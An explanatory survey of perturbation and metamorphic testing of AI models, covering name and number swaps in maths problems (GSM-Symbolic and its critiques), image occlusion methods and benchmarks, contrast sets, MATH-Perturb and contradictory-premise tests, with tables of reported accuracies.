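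The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose a model screens 1,000 applications in both versions and 60 decisions differ. If 45 favour the man and 15 the woman, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. If the split is 30 to 30, the changes show that the model is unstable but not that it favours either sex.

A name also hints at age, social class and nationality, so a tester needs many names for each group before attributing a difference in the model's answers to gender or ethnicity. The difference is unfair only if the group is irrelevant to the right answer. For example, a model can fairly consider pregnancy as a cause of nausea in one patient but not another, because a doctor would do the same.

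### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known swapping study deals with arithmetic. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. In one problem, a child has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and a tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys. The answer is 14 balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and adds the condition

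x + y + z + answer = total

A program fills in new values that satisfy the condition and calculates the new answer. Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each template, for a total of 5,000 mutants, and tested 25 models on them. They also made harder versions with extra steps, and versions with an added clause that should not affect the answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models. The two o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

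| Model | Seeds | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

When only names changed, average scores stayed close to those on the seed problems. Changing the numbers lowered them more, and changing both lowered them further. Scores also varied between the 50 versions of the test, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues took all this as evidence that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The problems with extra clauses are weaker evidence for that view, since they usually require more steps and are harder for anyone.

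### Were the drops real?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), Desi Ivanova and colleagues objected that the seed scores rest on only 100 questions, so most of the drops are within the margin of error. Testing each model separately, they found that three of the 25 did significantly worse on the mutants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results are doubtful, because in Mirzadeh and colleagues' table Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b have exactly the same mutant scores as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error. Taking the models together, Ivanova and colleagues found weak evidence of a general decline.

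They also pointed out that the mutants contain larger numbers. The toy template draws the number of bouncy balls from 85 to 200, so it can never produce the original answer of 14. From a separate test of addition, they estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in this template right 82.1% of the time, compared with 86.6% for numbers closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the estimated gap was only 0.8 points.

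In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a student who understands a problem can solve it again when the name Sophie is changed to Anna, so any variation is a bad sign. Gemma2-9b sometimes failed on a problem with new names after solving the original. Their point about stability is fair, and it is the reason for reporting flip rates, but it does not show that models generally do worse on new versions, as we would expect if they had memorized the old ones.

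Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, settled part of the dispute by rerunning 20 of the open-weight models. They compared each seed with its own mutants and allowed for differences in problem difficulty. Eight models' performance changed significantly, without correction for the number of models tested. For four of those eight, the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. Five of the eight showed no significant change with any of four other prompt formats. Długosz and colleagues conclude that only two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, seem to have relied purely on learned patterns. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from 2024 or earlier.

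### The five small kiwis

The irrelevant clause lowered scores far more than new names and numbers did, and the critics agree that this drop was statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem that lacked the clause did not reliably help.

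The clause may not be irrelevant, though. People rarely mention small fruit in an arithmetic problem without a reason, so a model may infer that it should leave them out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this explanation with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones. GPT-5.5 then rejected every problem whose clause it thought a reasonable solver might use in the calculation, which left 117. One of the clauses it kept says that some of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, and one it rejected gives last month's price for the same item.

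On all 945 problems, the drops closely matched those in the original study. On the 117 problems, they were between zero and two points, too small to distinguish from chance. Newer models cannot fully explain the smaller drops, because the GPT-4o tested was the version current when the Apple paper appeared. On this evidence, much of the original drop came from invalid or ambiguous mutants.

The filter weakens that conclusion, though. A language model judged which clauses were clearly irrelevant, and it may have removed the ones that language models tend to misread, including some that would not trouble a person. A second judge kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were again indistinguishable from zero. But that judge was Claude Opus 4.6, which had written the clauses and was one of the models under test. A better check would be to give the rejected problems to people and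 count how many the added clauses mislead.

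## Covering part of an image

Covering part of a photograph removes information, whereas an entity swap replaces it. The model's answer should stay the same as long as enough of the subject remains visible, just as people still recognise a car behind a lamppost. If the cover hides what the question is about, the seed's answer no longer applies, and the model should reply that it can't tell.

Testers use four main kinds of occlusion operator.

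| Operator | What it does | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | Covers one small square at a time, in every position | Mapping the regions an answer depends on |
| Random patches | Removes a set share of the picture in small pieces | Measuring how much a model can lose |
| Target mask | Covers the object itself, or only its background | Separating the object from its surroundings |
| Realistic object | Places something ordinary in front of the target | Imitating everyday occlusion |

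### The sliding square

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network that labels photographs locates the object or just uses the surrounding scene. They covered each part of a photograph in turn with a grey square and recorded the probability the network gave to the correct label.

Suppose the photograph is 224 pixels wide and high, and the square is 32 pixels wide and moves 16 pixels at a time. The square's left edge can be at pixel 0, 16, 32 and so on up to 192, which makes (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions. The top edge also has 13 positions, so the tester runs the model on 13 × 13 = 169 mutants, plus once on the seed.

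To turn these runs into a map, the tester gives each position a score. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) uses

score = 1 − p′/p

where p is the probability of the label on the seed and p′ is its probability on the mutant. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.80 on the seed, 0.20 with the dog's face covered and 0.76 with some grass covered. The face then scores 0.75 and the grass 0.05. The program adds each score to all the pixels under that square, and the totals form the map. Because the squares overlap, most pixels lie under four of them, but a pixel in the corner of the picture lies under only one. A plain sum therefore makes the edges look less important than they are, which the tester can correct by dividing each pixel's total by the number of squares that covered it.

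In one of Zeiler and Fergus's three examples, the network labelled a photograph of a dog with a ball "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square hid the dog's face but not the ball, the label changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the label depended most on the wheel. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network locates objects, but three pictures are too few to show how often it does.

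The size of the square affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compared squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels a good compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Covering some regions raised the score for "tiger cat", perhaps because those regions contained signs of a different class.

Covering one square at a time can also miss redundant evidence. If a car has two visible wheels and the network needs only one, covering either wheel alone changes nothing, and the map shows neither as important. Testing every pair of positions would reveal this, but it takes 14,196 runs instead of 169.

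### Graded damage and missing patches

A sliding-square map explains a model's answer to one picture, but comparing models requires many pictures and a scale of severity. The standard template for such tests is ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019. It applies graded amounts of noise, blur, bad weather and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. For each kind of damage, the tester adds up a model's error rates at all severity levels and divides by the same sum for a reference model, as Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) explain in *VLM-RobustBench*. The reference model is AlexNet, a network from 2012. If a model's error rates at three levels are 20%, 30% and 40% and AlexNet's are 50%, 60% and 70%, the result is 90/180, or 50%. The average over all kinds of damage is called the mean corruption error, and a lower score is better.

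*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) compared vision transformers with convolutional networks at increasing levels of occlusion. Convolutional networks are an older type of model that slides small filters across the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats each one as a token, much as a language model treats pieces of words. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. The researchers blacked out a chosen number of randomly selected patches in each picture and ran every model on the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set.

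When half of each picture was blacked out, the convolutional network ResNet50 labelled 0.1% of the pictures correctly, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, labelled 70% correctly. DeiT-B, a larger transformer, scored 37% with 90% of each picture missing.

These scores depend heavily on the size of the patches as well as the total area covered. Suppose an object fills nine small patches. If each patch has an even chance of being covered, all nine are covered together in only about one in 500 pictures (0.5⁹), so part of the object nearly always stays visible. If the tester instead divides the picture into 16 large blocks and the object lies inside one of them, the whole object is covered half the time. Consistent with this, Naseer and colleagues found that the transformers' lead shrank considerably when the missing blocks were large.

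The area covered is also a poor measure of how much useful information is missing. In another version of the test, Naseer and colleagues used a separate model to find the foreground and removed patches from there first. They note that a tenth of the pixels can hold half of the foreground information.

Differences in training may explain part of the transformers' advantage. The DeiT models were trained on heavily altered pictures, which also helps with other kinds of damage. On ImageNet-C, ResNet50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7%, compared with 65.3% for a version trained on altered pictures and 54.6% for DeiT-S.

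### Is the patch itself the problem?

ResNet50's score of 0.1% is suspiciously low, because half of each picture was still visible and DeiT-S could identify most of the same pictures. Black squares are rare in the training images, and they add sharp edges and corners to the picture. ResNet50 may therefore be responding to the squares themselves, in which case the test is a poor measure of how well it handles missing information.

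Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) found strong evidence for this objection in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and a ResNet-50 labelled the result "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the pattern of squares. Across 10,000 ImageNet pictures, blacking out patches shifted the model's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original subject.

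An experiment by Naseer and colleagues suggests the same thing. They shrank each photograph to 128 pixels wide and placed it in a corner of a black picture 224 pixels wide. No part of the photograph was covered, but about two-thirds of the picture was black. ResNet50 scored 5.4% and DeiT-S scored 62.9%. Shrinking the photographs probably explains some of the errors, but not a score as low as ResNet50's.

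The problem affects maps as well as scores. LIME is a method that covers many combinations of regions and estimates how much each region contributes to the answer. Jain and colleagues tested it with eight fill colours. For the ResNet, the regions it ranked as most important matched across colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. A 32-pixel sliding square hides only 2% of a picture, so it probably distorts the result less. A tester should still check that the map looks similar with another fill.

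There are several ways to make the cover less of a distraction, each with a drawback.

**Changing the fill.** A grey square is closer than a black one to the average photograph. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a version of the sliding square filled with random pixels. No colour is neutral for every picture, so trying several is more useful than searching for a single best one.

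Blurring part of an image creates no hard edges and keeps the colours roughly right. But it leaves some of the information in place, and the blur itself can cause errors.

**Deleting the tokens.** A tester can remove a patch from a vision transformer's input without replacing it. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept most of its original answers, and its wrong answers were usually related to the image's subject. The method doesn't work for convolutional networks, which need a complete image. The ResNet in their comparison received black squares instead, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design.

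Jain and colleagues also trained both networks on pictures with half the patches removed. The ResNet's answers then changed much less often under masking, which suggests that unfamiliarity with masked pictures had caused many of its earlier errors. But the retrained network is a different model, so its score does not describe the one already in use. Users of a commercial model generally can't retrain it this way.

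A realistic object, such as a bottle or a traffic sign, is familiar, but covering part of an image with one gives the model something else to label. If a ball hides most of a dog, "ball" may be a reasonable label for the picture.

As a control for any of these, the tester can cover an equally large area of unimportant background and compare the two accuracy drops. If the drops are about equal, the cover itself is probably responsible. If accuracy falls only when the cover hides the object, missing information is the better explanation.

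If a model fails because the covered image is unfamiliar, that changes the explanation for the failure, but the model has still failed. A strip of black tape on a camera lens is also unfamiliar, and users would still get the wrong answer. Levine and Feizi's patch certificates avoid this problem because they hold whatever the patch contains.

### How well people recognise covered objects

People are a useful reference because their performance shows whether a heavily covered picture still contains enough information to identify the object. In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017) showed 21 volunteers pictures of 325 objects with only randomly chosen parts visible. They saw each picture for 25 to 150 milliseconds and chose one of five categories: animals, chairs, faces, fruits or vehicles.

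Participants were right 80% of the time when about 35% of the object was visible and 59% of the time when about 10% was visible, compared with 20% for guessing. They also did well with unfamiliar shapes they had never seen partly hidden, so their skill did not depend on practice with the same kind of object. These scores probably underestimate human ability, since people normally have longer than a seventh of a second to look.

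In another version, the object appeared behind a black surface instead of having parts missing, which made it easier to recognize. People can see from a visible cover why part of the object is missing, whereas the ResNet in Jain and colleagues' tests treated similar black shapes as the subject of the picture.

Tang and colleagues ran five convolutional networks on the same objects. They trained a simple classifier on each network's output for whole objects, then tested it on partial ones. The networks did about as well as people on whole objects but worse whenever less than 40% of an object was visible. Training AlexNet further on the whole objects did not help.

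The volunteers' accuracy fell sharply when a noise pattern immediately followed the picture. Tang and colleagues suggest that the noise interrupted feedback in the brain, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones or to each other. Adding a feedback loop to AlexNet brought it closer to human accuracy on partial objects, but Tang and colleagues caution that networks without feedback might also learn to recognise them. Naseer and colleagues' later results for vision transformers, which have no such loop, are consistent with that possibility, though their study used different pictures and did not test people.

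### Occlusion compared with other changes

Vision-language models take both a picture and a question as input. Saxena and colleagues tested 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on 869 questions from MMBench, which mostly require looking at the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a harder exam that relies more on subject knowledge. They used 49 kinds of image change, most of them at three severities. Three kinds covered part of the picture: one hid the centre, one placed a patch at random over 5%, 15% or 25% of the picture, and one added a grid of small masks.

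Occlusion lowered accuracy less than some changes that don't cover any of the image. The table gives the accuracy drop on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the models at the highest severity.

| Change | Molmo2-4B | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Sixfold enlargement | 33.1 | 29.4 |
| Elastic distortion | 23.9 | 23.2 |
| Zoom blur | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Covered centre | 9.0 | 5.7 |

Turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 points across the nine models in the main comparison. Even a mild "glass blur", which imitates a view through textured glass, lowered it by 8.1 points. Heavy JPEG compression, which leaves visible blotches, reduced the accuracy of the Qwen and InternVL models by less than one point. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the most harmful changes disturb the fine spatial structure of the patches that these models use as tokens.

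Severity was also a poor guide to difficulty. In 30% of cases on MMBench, a more severe version of the same change did less harm than a milder one. A tester who increases severity until accuracy falls could therefore miss failures at lower levels.

Saxena and colleagues also asked every question without its picture, because judging the size of a drop requires knowing how much the model needs the picture. Molmo2-4B scored 88.5% on MMBench with the picture and 44.9% without it, a difference of 43.6 points. Covering the centre lowered the score by 9.0 points, about a fifth of that difference. On MMMU-Pro, having the picture raised Qwen3-VL-4B's score by only 7.1 points, and image changes raised it slightly on average. A small drop on that benchmark is therefore not evidence that the model handles damaged images well.

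Some of the drop from occlusion is unavoidable. Saxena and colleagues kept the original answer key for every mutant, even if the cover hid what the question asked about. If it hid the only bird in a picture, a model asked about the bird's colour could only guess. The nine-point drop is therefore an upper estimate of how much accuracy Molmo2-4B lost on valid mutants.

### Realistic objects in front of the target

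*Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces O-Bench, a benchmark built from photographs in which the target object was fully visible. For each photograph, a language model suggested an object that could plausibly appear in the scene, and an image generator drew it on a transparent background. A program then pasted it into the photograph at ten random sizes and positions, and the language model chose the most natural result. People checked about 40,000 pictures and kept 1,365. Because the researchers had the original photographs, they knew exactly what the added object hid.

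The benchmark has 4,588 questions in five groups. Liu and colleagues tested 22 models on them and gave three volunteers 500 questions each. The table compares the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this object partly hide that one? | 84.5% | 97.0% | 50% |
| Is this object partly hidden? | 76.7% | 96.7% | 50% |
| Which description fits the whole object? | 66.3% | 91.3% | 25% |
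| Reasoning about the hidden part | 51.1% | 84.0% | 25% |
| What share of the object is hidden? | 32.5% | 79.0% | 25% |
| Average | 62.2% | 89.6% | 35% |

The gap is far too large to result from the small number of volunteers. But all the models are more than a year old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Many errors occurred because the models did not notice the cover. Most of the open-weight models recognised fewer than half of the partly hidden objects as hidden, and models usually underestimated how much was missing. Larger versions of the same model did not always do better. Turning on a reasoning mode raised the average score of three models by about five points.

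O-Bench does not compare answers to the same question with and without the cover, so it does not measure a drop in accuracy. Some of its questions are also difficult for reasons other than occlusion. To estimate the hidden share of an object, for example, a model has to choose between ranges only five percentage points wide, and a question about the number of tyres on a partly hidden truck also tests counting. The clearest sign that occlusion itself matters comes from the description task, where average accuracy across all 22 models was 57.3% when less than 20% of the object was hidden and 36.8% when at least 40% was. However, the two groups contain different objects, so a stronger test would repeat each question on the uncovered photograph.

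### Hidden objects and robot control

When a model controls a robot, a hidden object can lead to a failed action instead of a wrong word. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Occ*, started from simulated tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a bowl inside. They placed an ordinary object on the line between the camera and something the robot needed, which made 2,000 occluded tasks. Severity is the share of the target's visible area that the new object hides:

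severity = (A_full − A_visible) / A_full

Here A_full is the target's area in the camera picture without the new object, and A_visible is the area that remains in view once the object is added. If the target is a bowl that takes up 1,000 pixels in the original picture and 300 after the object is added, the severity is 70%.

The researchers labelled tasks light, medium or heavy by their rank within each of four sets, not by fixed limits. In one set, "light" includes anything up to about 60% hidden, and "heavy" starts at 89%, so some tasks are harder than their labels suggest.

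The table gives the share of tasks that five existing models completed using only the main camera.

| Model | Original tasks | All occluded tasks | Object to handle hidden | Destination hidden | Both hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniVLA | 88.3% | 57.1% | 47.8% | 81.9% | 28.0% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7% | 40.7% | 28.9% | 67.5% | 13.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.8% | 48.0% | 35.2% | 77.9% | 16.6% |
| π-0 | 89.3% | 49.3% | 40.8% | 70.8% | 25.1% |
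| π-0.5 | 90.0% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 67.9% | 9.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT scored best on the original tasks but only third on the occluded ones. Hiding the object to be handled did much more harm than hiding the destination. Li and colleagues explain that a robot must locate an object precisely to grasp it, but can often put it down in roughly the right place. Severity does not explain the difference, since a slightly larger share of the hidden-destination tasks was in the heavy group.

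To check that each task was still possible, Li and colleagues took the robot's movements from a successful recording of the original task and replayed them in the new scene. They kept the task only if the movements still worked. This rules out scenes where an added object blocks the arm. But the replay doesn't use the camera image, so it doesn't show whether a person with the same camera view could find an object that is 90% hidden.

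An occluding object can make a robot fail by hiding information or by being unfamiliar, and a second camera on the robot's wrist helps to separate these causes. Adding the wrist camera's view raised success by 22 to 46 percentage points on the occluded tasks, compared with only 2 to 8 points on the original tasks. The added object was still in the main camera's view, so much of the drop in success came from missing information. Placing the same object beside the target instead of in front of it would show how much of the rest came from the extra clutter.

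Li and colleagues also trained a model to generate the likely wrist-camera view from the main picture before choosing an action. It completed 65.1% of the occluded tasks, compared with 57.1% for the best existing model. It completed 74.0% when it received the real wrist-camera view.

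## Changes that should alter the answer

Most of the tests so far check that a model keeps its answer when nothing important has changed. A model can also fail by repeating its old answer after a change that matters. The table shows two mutants of this problem: "A pack holds 8 pens. Ana buys 3 packs and loses 2 pens. How many pens does she have left?" Each mutant changes one word, using three single-letter edits.

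| Version | Edit | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | None | 3 × 8 − 2 = 22 |
| Harmless edit | "buys" becomes "gets" | 22 |
| Decisive edit | "loses 2 pens" becomes "loses 2 packs" | (3 − 2) × 8 = 8 |

A model that answers 22 every time passes the test with the harmless edit but fails the one where the edit changes the answer. No measure of edit size can distinguish the two mutants. A tester has to understand the problem to see that only one needs a new answer, and then work out that answer, so these tests are mostly small and handmade. They are also a useful check on training that teaches a model to ignore small edits, because of the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues described.

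### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) covers ten language datasets. Researchers who knew each dataset well edited its test items by hand, changing as little as possible but usually changing the right answer. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. One item pairs two photographs with the true statement that two chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The statement becomes false if "two" becomes "three" or "chow dogs" becomes "cats".

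The edits are meant to expose habits that help a model score well on ordinary test items. In DROP, a dataset of questions about numbers in a passage, 2 is the most common answer to "How many" questions, so a model can gain marks by favouring it. The editors did not look at any model's answers, so that the sets would not target one model's quirks. Most edits took one to three minutes.

Gardner and colleagues scored models by consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model answers the seed and every mutant correctly. This is worst-case accuracy where each mutant has its own correct answer. The table gives scores out of 100 for five of the datasets, each with a strong model of the time.

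| Task | Seeds | Mutants | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Whether a statement about two photographs is true | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers in a passage | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The last task is to identify which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The program scored 95.7% on a standard grammar benchmark, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs like this one. Tossing a coin for each sentence would get both right 25% of the time. The program's answer seems to depend mostly on the words "demanded talks with" and very little on what follows.

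Lower scores could also mean that the mutants are harder or flawed. To check, team members who had not written the edits answered at least 100 seeds and their mutants from each of four datasets. On film reviews, their scores were 0.4 points lower on the mutants than on the seeds, while the model's were 9.6 points lower. On Quoref, which asks whom or what a passage refers to, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, so harder or faulty items may explain almost half of the model's drop.

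### When the old method stops working

Contrast sets change the answer, and the hard mutants in *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) also change the method needed to reach it. Twelve doctoral students wrote a simple and a hard mutant for each of 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, making as few changes as possible. Both mutants have new answers, but the method that solves the original problem still works only on the simple one.

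In one seed, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard mutant, the three present in a specific order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The three must still be neighbours, but the one in the middle must present second, which happens a third of the time, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

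The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the 18 models.

| Model | Seeds | Simple mutants | Hard mutants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |

The paper's headline drops, 16.49 percentage points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, are measured from simple mutants to hard ones. Measured from the seeds, they are 15.8 and 14.3 points.

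These drops alone don't show that models reused the old method, because the hard mutants also require harder mathematics. Huang and colleagues therefore read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorized habits, such as assuming that the original conditions still held. Because the sample was so small, the true share for o1-mini could be from about a fifth to three-fifths.

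One of o1-mini's errors is hard to explain as a lack of skill. The seed problem is to find all integer values of *n* that satisfy an equation. The hard mutant changes the equation and requires only the smallest value. The model found 10 and 13, which both satisfy the new equation, and gave both instead of just 10. In 20 repeated attempts, it was right 15 times and made the same mistake the other five.

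Showing models the seed and its solution first helped nearly all of them on the simple mutants. On the hard mutants, it corrected some answers but introduced new errors, so the net gain was less than five points in most cases.

Later models do better on harder rewrites, although the evidence comes from small tests. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote competition problems to make them harder. On 30 AIME problems, GPT-5's score fell from 93.3% to 86.7%, a net loss of two problems, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 90%. Both models solved every problem in a second, easier set before and after rewriting. But GPT-5 also screened the rewrites for faults, and it may have rejected some that it would have failed.

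In 2025, reasoning models still missed edits outside mathematics that should have changed their answers. *NumPert* (2025) changed numbers in true claims to make them false. In one set-up, DeepSeek-R1-32B judged 82% of the unedited claims correctly. After the edits, it recognised between 23% and 89% of them as false, depending on how the number had changed.

### Seven families of edits in one competition

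The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is an annual contest for AI systems that solve difficult mathematics problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) introduces a companion contest. Each entrant's program receives a problem and a model that solves it, may inspect the model's internal numbers, and must predict whether the model would still succeed after the organisers edit the problem. The edits fall into seven families, which the table illustrates with the pen problem.

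| Family | Made-up example |
|---|---|
| Rephrase | "How many pens remain?" |
| Rename | Ana becomes Eva |
| Domain | Packs of pens become boxes of eggs |
| Distract | "Each pen costs $2." |
| Typos | "pens" becomes "pnes" |
| Expert perturbation | The pack holds "10 pens, in base eight" |
| Expert no-solution | "She has an odd number of pens left." |

Six of the seven families of mutation preserve the answer. The seventh makes the problem unanswerable by removing essential information or adding a premise that contradicts the rest. For example, if the original problem leaves Ana with 22 pens and the added premise says she has an odd number left, the correct response is that the problem has no solution.

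The organisers' paper describes a majority rule, under which an answer is spurious if most of the mutants defeat the model. One team of entrants, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, found that all 82 published cases fit a different rule. It applies only if the model solves the seed on every attempt. Let a₀ be the model's accuracy on the seed, here 1, and a_f its accuracy on mutants from family f. The label depends on the largest drop:

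drop = max over f of (a₀ − a_f)

The answer counts as robust if the largest drop in solve rate from the seed to any family of variants is at most 0.10, and as spurious if it is at least 0.25. Cases in between get no label. If a model solves a seed every time, 95% of its rephrased versions and 60% of its no-solution versions, the largest drop is 0.40 and the label is "spurious". Poor results on one family are enough for that label, which does not show whether the model changed an answer it should have kept or kept one it should have changed.

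Štefánik and colleagues list some large drops in score. On one problem, GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% after rephrasing, and on another, the open-weight model Qwen3.5 fell from 100% to 10% when the problem was changed to have no solution. They chose these examples to show that the edits can work, so the drops are not typical. Across 130 problems in *MathRobust-LV* (2025), harmless rewording lowered GPT-5's score by less than one point.

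### Contradictory premises

Ishraq and colleagues analysed which families of edits produced the "spurious" labels. Across eight systems, the no-solution edits caused a large enough drop to receive the label in 43% of cases, while each kind of surface edit did so in 10% or fewer. These percentages come from only seven problems, so they could easily change with a larger sample.

They then ran a larger test on competition problems. Other researchers had added contradictions to these problems, and people had checked the altered versions. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small open-weight reasoning model, pointed out the contradiction in none of 274 attempts and gave the original problem's answer in 44%. Qwen3.5-4B hit the 16,000-token limit before finishing in 79% of its attempts. Its result is less clear than Skywork's because a higher limit might have let it find the contradiction.

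Recognising a problem may make a model less careful. In another experiment with 177 problems, Ishraq and colleagues estimated how familiar each was to Qwen3.5-4B from how well the model could predict its wording. The model reported the contradiction in 23% of attempts on the most familiar fifth of the problems and 39% on the least familiar fifth. Problem length accounts for part of the difference, and the study covers only one model.

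### The difficulty probe

Ishraq and colleagues predicted the labels with a probe, a simple formula that estimates a property of an input from a model's internal numbers. Their probe estimates a problem's difficulty, because they assumed that models answer easy problems more robustly.

1. Qwen3.5-4B solves each of 497 competition problems twice. The logarithm of the number of tokens it writes, averaged over the two attempts, is the problem's difficulty.
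2. The model under study reads each problem without answering it. At every layer, the program averages the model's internal numbers over all the tokens.
3. For each layer, the program fits a weighted sum of these averages that predicts difficulty. The mean prediction over all layers is the difficulty score.
4. Given a new problem, the program predicts "robust" if the score is below a threshold and "spurious" otherwise.

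On 34 labelled cases with small models, the probe was right 28 times, compared with 24 for predictions based on the length of the problem text and 18 for always giving the same prediction for each model. On the organisers' 14 hidden cases, the probe was right 10 times, only one more than the fixed predictions. The 34 cases are also a generous test, because Ishraq and colleagues had used them to decide that easier should mean more robust.

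The probe usually rated robust cases as easier than spurious ones on competition problems, but this relation reversed on problems from MATH. In random pairs of one robust and one spurious case, it rated the robust case as easier 88% of the time among the 34 competition cases. Among the 137 MATH cases it did so only 35% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

The most likely reason for the reversal is that the edits differed. Domain edits, which move a problem to a new setting, produced most of the "spurious" labels on MATH. The organisers had applied them to 88% of the easiest problems but only 45% of the hardest, so easy problems had more chances to fail. On 39 MATH problems without domain edits, easier problems were again more robust, although Ishraq and colleagues chose this group after seeing the reversal. The probe may therefore work only for the mix of edits used to produce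 the labels it was tuned on.

### Benchmarks with the picture blacked out

A tester can remove so much of an image that the model should no longer be sure of its answer. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) blacked out half or three quarters of each picture, or left it out entirely, and asked seven open-weight vision-language models the usual benchmark questions. POPE asks whether a named object is in the picture, A-OKVQA asks questions that also need general knowledge, and MME covers a range of visual skills. The table gives accuracy in percent for the largest model, Qwen3-VL-32B.

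| Benchmark | Whole picture | Half black | Three quarters black | No picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 96 | 87 | 81 | 50 |
| A-OKVQA | 90 | 79 | 72 | 51 |
| MME | 92 | 86 | 81 | 54 |

On POPE, the whole picture adds 46 points (96 − 50). With three quarters of it blacked out, the model still gained 31 points, about two-thirds of the full benefit. It kept 54% of the benefit on A-OKVQA and 71% on MME.

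The no-picture score is mainly a measure of the benchmark. Half of POPE's answers are "yes", so a score of 50% means that the questions alone don't help the model. Guessing would score 25% on the standard multiple-choice version of A-OKVQA, which has four options per question, though Lan and colleagues also call the 51% score there close to chance. A model that reaches 51% must be answering many questions from their wording and general knowledge, so high scores on such questions are poor evidence of good vision.

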